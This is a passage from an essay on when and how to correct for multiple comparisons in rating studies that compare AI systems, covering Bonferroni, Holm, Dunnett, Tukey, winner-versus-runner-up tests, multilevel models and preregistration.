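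Chance is sometimes the right explanation for a significant result in a rating study. In the 2023 partner study, for example, a significant result for BM or SF would have been a false positive, because both systems ignore the partner. Rothman's argument fits tests between systems better, because two different systems are rarely exactly equally good, but a study can still rank them in the wrong order.

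Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, argues that the correction addresses a question researchers rarely ask. If one of 20 corrected tests is significant, he writes, researchers can conclude that two groups differ, but not in which way. He compares them to a doctor who orders 20 lab tests and learns only that some are abnormal.

This misunderstands the method. Frane replies that the comparison fits a single overall test but not a set of Bonferroni-corrected tests. Bonferroni and Holm limit the risk of a false positive whichever null hypotheses are true, so researchers can say which specific hypotheses they reject.

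Perneger also finds it absurd that the reading of one comparison should depend on how many others the researcher made. By that logic, a patient's red-cell measurement could be abnormal on its own but normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. Goeman (2022), in a review of a later paper on the subject, explains that the correction ensures that at least 95% of studies will contain no false positives. This guarantee covers the whole study, so it has to depend on how many tests the study contains. The evidence about the single comparison stays the same, and a reader who cares only about that comparison can use the uncorrected p-value.

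Perneger's most practical objection is that there is no theory for deciding which tests to count. He asks whether the count should include unpublished tests, tests in other papers on the same data, and all the tests a researcher runs in a lifetime. He predicts that if correction became routine, cynical researchers would publish one p-value at a time. His objection is a good argument against counting tests mechanically, but researchers can still choose a family of tests by asking which ones a particular conclusion depends on.

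Even Perneger accepts correction in some situations, such as repeating one test in many subsamples or searching for associations without a prior hypothesis. Testing fourteen gesture systems the same way, without predicting which will succeed, is similar. He also considers correction appropriate for repeated decisions, such as whether a factory should ship each batch of light bulbs. A yearly contest that names winners by a fixed rule is more like the factory's repeated decisions than a single medical study.

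### What each kind of error costs

Suppose 50 studies each test 20 captioning systems against chance, with 500 judgments per system. Of the 1,000 systems, 100 have a true score of 55% and the other 900 are at chance. On average, the results above chance would be:

| Significance level | Real effects found | Real effects missed | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05, uncorrected | 59 | 41 | 20 |
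| 0.0025, Bonferroni over 20 tests | 20 | 80 | 1 |

Researchers who screen many systems and announce the striking results have reason to correct, because without correction about a quarter of the systems they announce are no better than chance. But Rothman is right that correction also causes researchers to miss real effects. It removes 19 false positives and misses 39 more real effects, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least twice as harmful as a missed effect.

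Whether correction is worthwhile also depends on how many systems have real effects. If 500 of the 1,000 had a true score of 55%, the correction would remove about 10 false positives but add almost 200 missed effects. It would then be worthwhile only if a false positive were nearly 19 times as bad as a missed effect.

Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, rejects both the condemnation of all corrections and the demand for them in almost every analysis. A developer choosing systems for a second round of testing can tolerate false leads, because the next round will expose most of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or no correction, works well here. A false positive in a public announcement is harder to undo. As Goeman points out, it gets much more attention than a missed effect, which is likely to stay hidden in the results section.

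Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) also consider the cost of doing the research. In their economic model, no correction is necessary if a study's cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses. For drug approval and program evaluation, they calculate that some correction is justified, but less than standard practice implies.

This is a possible reason to treat the two kinds of tests in the gesture challenges differently. Testing another system against chance requires about 900 more votes, but once the organizers have votes on ten systems, they can run all 45 between-system tests at almost no extra cost. The argument is only partial because a challenge also has large fixed costs. The organizers did not give this reason themselves.

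### Confirmatory and exploratory studies

Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, base the decision to correct on the study's purpose. A confirmatory study is meant to give definitive proof of a key hypothesis specified in advance. If that proof depends on several tests, Bender and Lange consider correction mandatory. An exploratory study has an objective but no such hypothesis, and they prefer to leave its tests uncorrected and label the results exploratory.

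Their reason is that no correction gives a reliable error rate when the data suggest which hypotheses to test, because nobody can say how many tests the researcher might have run. False positives still matter in exploratory work, so the remedy is to test the hypotheses in a new study. Jones and Bergen, for example, chose their GPT-4 prompt in an exploratory Turing test and then tested it in new games.

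For confirmatory studies, Bender and Lange define a family as the tests that together support one conclusion. Suppose a trial compares three new treatments with a standard one. The researchers could treat all six pairwise comparisons as one family. If the main goal is to compare each new treatment with the standard, those three tests can form one family and the three comparisons among the new treatments another.

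They also give an example of researchers who did not plan for this. Four 1998 papers from a large British diabetes study contained 298 p-values. The Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold would have been 0.00017, which they consider too strict to detect any real effect. They conclude that the researchers should have named a primary comparison and a primary outcome at the start.

With three conditions, there is a simple alternative to Holm's method. The analyst first tests whether all three are equal and, only if that test is significant, compares each pair at the uncorrected 0.05 level. If all three are equal, the first test stops the analysis 95% of the time. If only two are equal, only one pair can produce a false positive. This method would have suited the audio study, which compared Dasheng AudioGen, a pipeline and real recordings. The method fails with four conditions because they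 can form two equal pairs with a large gap between the pairs. The first test is then almost always significant, and the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10%.

### Claims about some, all or each of the hypotheses

In *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, Rubin (2021) argues that whether a correction is needed depends on how a claim combines its tests. His main example comes from a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colors of jelly beans for a link with acne and find a significant result only for green.

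Suppose the claim is that at least one color causes acne. The null hypothesis is that no color does, and one significant result is enough to reject it. If the null hypothesis is true, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level give the researcher a 64% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so testing this claim requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

A claim that all 20 colors cause acne, however, needs no correction. Its null hypothesis is that at least one color is harmless, and the researcher can reject it only if all 20 tests are significant. If a color is harmless, its test has at most a 5% chance of being significant, so the chance that all 20 tests are significant is also at most 5%.

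It is hard to establish that a system beats every baseline. If a system is better than four baselines and each test has 80% power, all four tests would reach significance only 41% of the time if they were independent. *Reversing Bonferroni* proposes looser thresholds, which for two independent tests would be √0.05, or about 0.22, each. But if the system easily beats one baseline and only equals the other, the chance of falsely claiming that it beats both rises to about 22%. Papers often include at least one weak baseline, so the ordinary 0.05 threshold is safer.

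Researchers disagree about whether to correct when they make a separate claim about each hypothesis. Rubin argues that the claim "green jelly beans cause acne" needs no correction because it depends on a single test. Testing 19 other colors increases the chance of a false positive for at least one color, but it doesn't change the chance of one for green.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, describes a researcher who compares men's and women's attitudes toward biology, chemistry and physics and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. If the researcher wants to draw a separate conclusion about each science, Rubin considers correcting for multiple comparisons inconsistent and a needless loss of power. In his view, corrected tests support only the claim that men's and women's attitudes differ toward at least one of the three sciences.

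That last step repeats Perneger's mistake. Biology's p-value of 0.011 is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167, so the researcher can identify biology as a significant result. Goeman adds that false positives can occur even when some of the null hypotheses are false. If two of the 20 colors really caused acne, uncorrected tests would still have a 60% chance of falsely implicating at least one of the other 18.

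Goeman also finds a logical problem with Rubin's rule. Suppose uncorrected tests are significant for teal and mauve jelly beans. Under the rule, the researcher may claim that teal and mauve jelly beans cause acne, but may not make the weaker claim that at least one color does. The rule works only if nobody combines the separate claims, and readers of a contest's results combine them when they list the systems that beat chance.

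### When only the significant result is published

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a captioning system, all of them performing at chance, and writes a paper about any version that scores significantly above 50%. The probability that at least one will is about 36%. If the paper discusses only that version, its claim depends on one test, so under Rubin's rule, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

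Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, accepts this consequence. He holds that the relevant error rate covers only the reported test and so remains 5%. He contrasts this with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that it covers everything the researcher did, including the search for a significant result. Rubin argues that if 20 athletes take a drug test and one tests positive, publicizing only that result does not make the test less accurate for that athlete.

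The analogy is partly right. In the example with 1,000 captioning systems, 20 of the 79 uncorrected results above chance are false, and that share does not depend on whether anyone publishes the other 921 results. But a reader who sees only the 79 cannot work out the share without knowing how many systems really beat chance, and the missing results are the best evidence about that. If only one of the developer's 20 versions gives a significant result, probably few of them work, whereas if 12 do, probably most of them work. The reader therefore needs to know the other results, not just how many tests the developer ran.

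Hiding results does more harm when the tests are alternative ways of supporting the same claim. Rubin describes a researcher who gets p = 0.061, removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result. He treats these as tests of two different statistical hypotheses, each with a 5% error rate. But the researcher would have made the same claim about the world if either test had been significant. Rubin puts the error rate on Mayo's view at 9.8%, but that figure is for independent tests. These two share all but one observation, so the true rate should be much closer to 5%.

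A researcher could do the same with the gesture system FSC, which beats chance only if ties are dropped. Publishing both p-values shows readers that the result depends on how ties are handled. A correction is a poor substitute, because it would require knowing every analysis the researcher would have been willing to report.

Rubin accepts that unpublished results can bias a broader conclusion, such as a claim about jelly beans in general based on a test of green ones. He expects readers and reviewers to ask about the other colors. Goeman is stricter and considers uncorrected tests defensible only if researchers present all the results side by side with equal emphasis. The organizers of the gesture challenges come close to meeting this condition because they published a score and an interval for every system, but a team that quotes only its own significant result from the same paper doesn't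 meet it.

### Which correction fits which claim

The table applies these arguments to common claims about k systems.

| Claim | Family | Error to limit | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "System A beats chance", with A named in advance | one test | a false positive for A | uncorrected test |
| "Some system beats chance" | k tests against chance | a false claim when all systems are at chance | compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/k |
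| "These are the systems that beat chance" | k tests against chance | FWER, or FDR for a shortlist | Holm, or Benjamini-Hochberg |
| "A is the best", with A chosen from the results | A against every other system | naming the wrong system | two-sided test of winner against runner-up |
| "Our system beats all baselines" | our system against each baseline | a false claim when any baseline is as good | every uncorrected test must succeed |
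| "Our system beats these particular baselines" | our system against each baseline | FWER | Dunnett's test |
| "These pairs of systems differ" | all k(k − 1)/2 pairs | FWER | Tukey's method |

For the five captioning systems introduced earlier, the conclusion depends on which claim the researcher makes. A, B, C and D each beat chance if the researcher named that system in advance. If the researcher instead lists every system that beats chance, only A and B remain after Holm's correction. The data don't support the claim that A is the best, because A leads B by only 2.2 points (p = 0.48).

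The claim "our system beats all baselines" becomes harder to establish with each added baseline, so a developer can make it easier to establish by leaving out a strong one. No correction for multiple comparisons prevents this. If A were the new system and E its only baseline, the data would support the claim with p = 0.026.

### A fixed baseline and a measured reference

Unlike the 50% baseline, a reference system's score has sampling error, and that error affects every comparison with the reference. If the reference happens to score 3 points too low, every comparison shifts by 3 points in the other system's favor.

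Suppose nine systems and a reference are all equally good, with the same number of judgments each. Nine uncorrected tests at the 5% level produce 0.45 false positives on average, whether they compare the systems with the reference or with chance. But the probability of at least one false positive is about 27% for tests against the reference, compared with 37% for independent tests against chance. False positives against a shared reference are more likely to occur together, so several systems beating the reference is weaker evidence than the same number beating chance.

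Dunnett's test accounts for this dependence. It measures the nine differences from the reference in standard errors and sets a threshold that the largest would exceed in only 5% of studies if all the systems were equal. In large samples, that threshold is 2.69, compared with 2.77 for Bonferroni.

Tukey's method does the same for all pairs. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too small to be significant, no other pair can be significant, so the method uses only the distribution of that largest gap. For ten systems, the threshold is 3.16 standard errors of a difference. Both methods assume approximately normal scores, and these thresholds also assume that the scores are equally precise.

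The table shows the lead a system needs with 500 judgments per condition and scores near 50%.

| Comparison | Threshold, in standard errors | Lead needed, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system against chance, uncorrected | 1.96 | 4.4 |
| Ten systems against chance, Bonferroni | 2.81 | 6.3 |
| Nine systems against a reference, Dunnett | 2.69 | 8.5 |
| All pairs of ten systems, Tukey | 3.16 | 10.0 |

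A system needs a larger lead over the reference than over chance because the reference has its own sampling error, even though Dunnett's threshold is lower than the Bonferroni one. Researchers can reduce that error by collecting more judgments for the reference. With 5,000 judgments in total, collecting three times as many for the reference as for each of the nine systems, rather than equal numbers, reduces the standard error of each difference from 3.16 to 2.83 points.

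### Testing the winner against the runner-up

If researchers decide to test whether system A is the best only after seeing it come first, they have chosen their hypothesis based on the results. The top-ranked system also tends to have been lucky. Even so, *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough, without correcting for all the systems that could have won.

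Their main example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151, with ten other options further behind. Trump had 276 of the 490 votes for the top two candidates, which gives p = 0.006, low enough to conclude that he really led. A Bonferroni correction for all 78 pairs of options would have required a p-value below 0.00064.

The proof has three steps:

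1. The null hypothesis is that at least one other candidate is as popular as the winner or more so. Rejecting it requires beating every rival, so only the largest p-value matters, as in Rubin's "all" claims.
2. Under the theorem's conditions, the largest p-value is the one for the runner-up.
3. Because the winner came first, its lead cannot be negative. This rules out half of the distribution that the lead would have if the top two were equally popular, so the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one doubles. Doubling a one-sided p-value gives the ordinary two-sided one.

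A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would therefore be too lenient, because it would produce a false winner in 10% of studies comparing two equally good systems.

Testing the winner against the runner-up does not require a stricter threshold when there are more competitors, because the runner-up also benefits from luck. Among ten equally good systems, the winner scores on average 1.5 standard errors too high and the runner-up 1.0 too high. The winner's lead is significant in only about one in a thousand studies. A false positive is most likely when two equally good systems are far ahead of the rest, which is effectively a test of just two systems.

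The theorem covers polls in which each person chooses one option, success rates with the same number of independent trials for every system, and Bradley-Terry tournaments in which every pair meets once. More generally, it requires the data to follow a type of distribution called an exponential family, with a formula that is symmetric in the competitors and, apart from their true strengths, gives uneven results no more weight than even ones. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) identifies a mistaken assumption in the original argument, apparently for data in which scores can tie, and derives a valid test. Exact ties are rare with hundreds of votes per system, so the two tests should differ little.

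Unequal numbers of votes are a bigger problem. Suppose the winner scores 60% and the runner-up 55%, each with 5,000 votes, while a third system scores 54% with 50 votes. The winner clearly beats the runner-up, but the third system could easily be better than both. Arena's chatbots have very different numbers of votes and face different opponents, so the theorem does not apply to its leaderboard. Correcting for all pairs of systems is a safe alternative.

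The 2022 gesture systems had almost equal numbers of votes. The highest-scoring synthetic system, FSH, led FSA by 3.4 points. The p-value for this difference is between about 0.10 and 0.15, depending on how ties affect the variance. Even this lenient test does not establish that FSH was the best synthetic system.

Researchers can continue down the ranking by testing second place against third, and so on, until a test is not significant. Hung and Fithian prove that this procedure keeps the FWER at or below 5%. In the Iowa poll, the procedure confirms the first four places and stops at a tie for fifth. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the same procedure for ranking algorithms by how many datasets each wins.

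Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) also say, in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, that showing a system is the best requires only an uncorrected test against the second-best. They still recommend looking at every pair, because the third-best system may be much cheaper to run and not significantly worse than the best. Choosing the cheaper system depends on other comparisons, which the single uncorrected test does not cover, and showing that little quality is lost would require an equivalence test.

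### Wider intervals, or estimates pulled together

Corrections can apply to confidence intervals as well as p-values, as with the Bonferroni intervals for chatbots. For the five captioning systems, each 95% interval becomes a 99% interval, which widens A's from 53.5%–62.4% to about 52%–64%. B's interval now just includes 50%, consistent with its corrected test. Dunnett's and Tukey's methods widen intervals for differences by using their own thresholds in place of 1.96. Hung and Fithian's method gives a lower limit for the winner's lead. In the Iowa poll, Trump had at least 7.5% more support than any rival, or at least 10.8% more with a refined version of the method.

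Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose using multilevel models instead. These models treat the systems' true scores as draws from a common distribution and pull each estimate toward the group's average. The pull is stronger when the systems seem to differ less.

The five captioning scores average 54.9% and have a variance of about 6.5 squared points. Sampling error alone would produce about 4.9, which leaves about 1.5 for real differences between systems. A simple version of the model then gives

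new estimate = average + (1.5/6.5) × (score − average)

Each system's estimate keeps only 23% of its distance from the average, so A's falls from 58.0% to 55.6% and E's rises from 51.0% to 54.0%. This reduces A's lead over E from 7 points to 1.6.

| Method | A's lead over E, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 7.0 | 0.8 to 13.2 |
| Dunnett, four systems against E | 7.0 | −0.7 to 14.7 |
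| Tukey, all ten pairs | 7.0 | −1.6 to 15.6 |
| Bonferroni, all ten pairs | 7.0 | −1.8 to 15.8 |
| Multilevel model | 1.6 | −1.3 to 4.6 |

All of the last four intervals include zero. The multilevel interval is much narrower than the other three and suggests that A's lead is under 5 points, while the others allow a lead of about 15. Greenland (2022), reviewing the same paper as Goeman, agrees with Rubin's argument but criticizes him for leaving out this middle course between conventional correction and none.

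The result depends on how much the systems' true scores vary, which is hard to estimate from only five systems. The calculation treats the estimated standard deviation of 1.2 points as exact, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 7 points. If it were 5 points, A's estimated lead over E would be 5.8 points.

The model can also make a system's result against chance look stronger, because it pulls scores toward the group's average instead of 50%. E's new interval runs from about 51% to 57%, so E now appears to beat chance, mainly because the other systems did. This is reasonable if the five systems are variants of one design, but not if E works on a different principle. For the same reason, an analyst should not include natural motion in a group of synthetic gesture systems.

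### What preregistration settles

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In the plan, they can specify which comparisons are the main ones, which tests form a family, how to treat ties and when to stop recruiting raters. For studies that test the data repeatedly during collection, Bender and Lange give a simple rule from clinical trials. With one primary outcome and at most ten planned tests, stopping only when p is below 0.01 keeps the overall false positive rate under 5%.

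A plan can also reduce the loss of power from correction by putting the hypotheses in order. The researcher tests them one at a time at the full 0.05 level and stops at the first result that is not significant. A false positive can occur only if the test of the first true null hypothesis on the list is significant, so the FWER stays at or below 5%. If the captioning researcher had registered the order A, B, C, D, E, the first four would count as better than chance, compared with two under Holm's method, but none would if E had come first.

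The order in which systems are compared must not depend on the results. Ackerman and colleagues, whose software can compare systems in a chosen order, suggest ranking language models by their number of parameters. This number is public before testing for some models, and it may predict quality.

Registering many tests does not reduce the number of false positives, so a researcher who lists all 45 pairs of ten systems as primary comparisons still needs to state whether and how they will correct for multiple comparisons. Registration also does not make p-values valid when many raters judge the same few clips or poems.

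Registration also cannot reveal every unreported analysis. Rubin describes a researcher who tries two departures from the registered plan and reports only the one that gives a significant result. Readers who compared the paper with the plan would see that the researcher had changed the analysis, but not that the researcher had also tried another change. Publishing the individual votes would at least let readers try the alternatives themselves.
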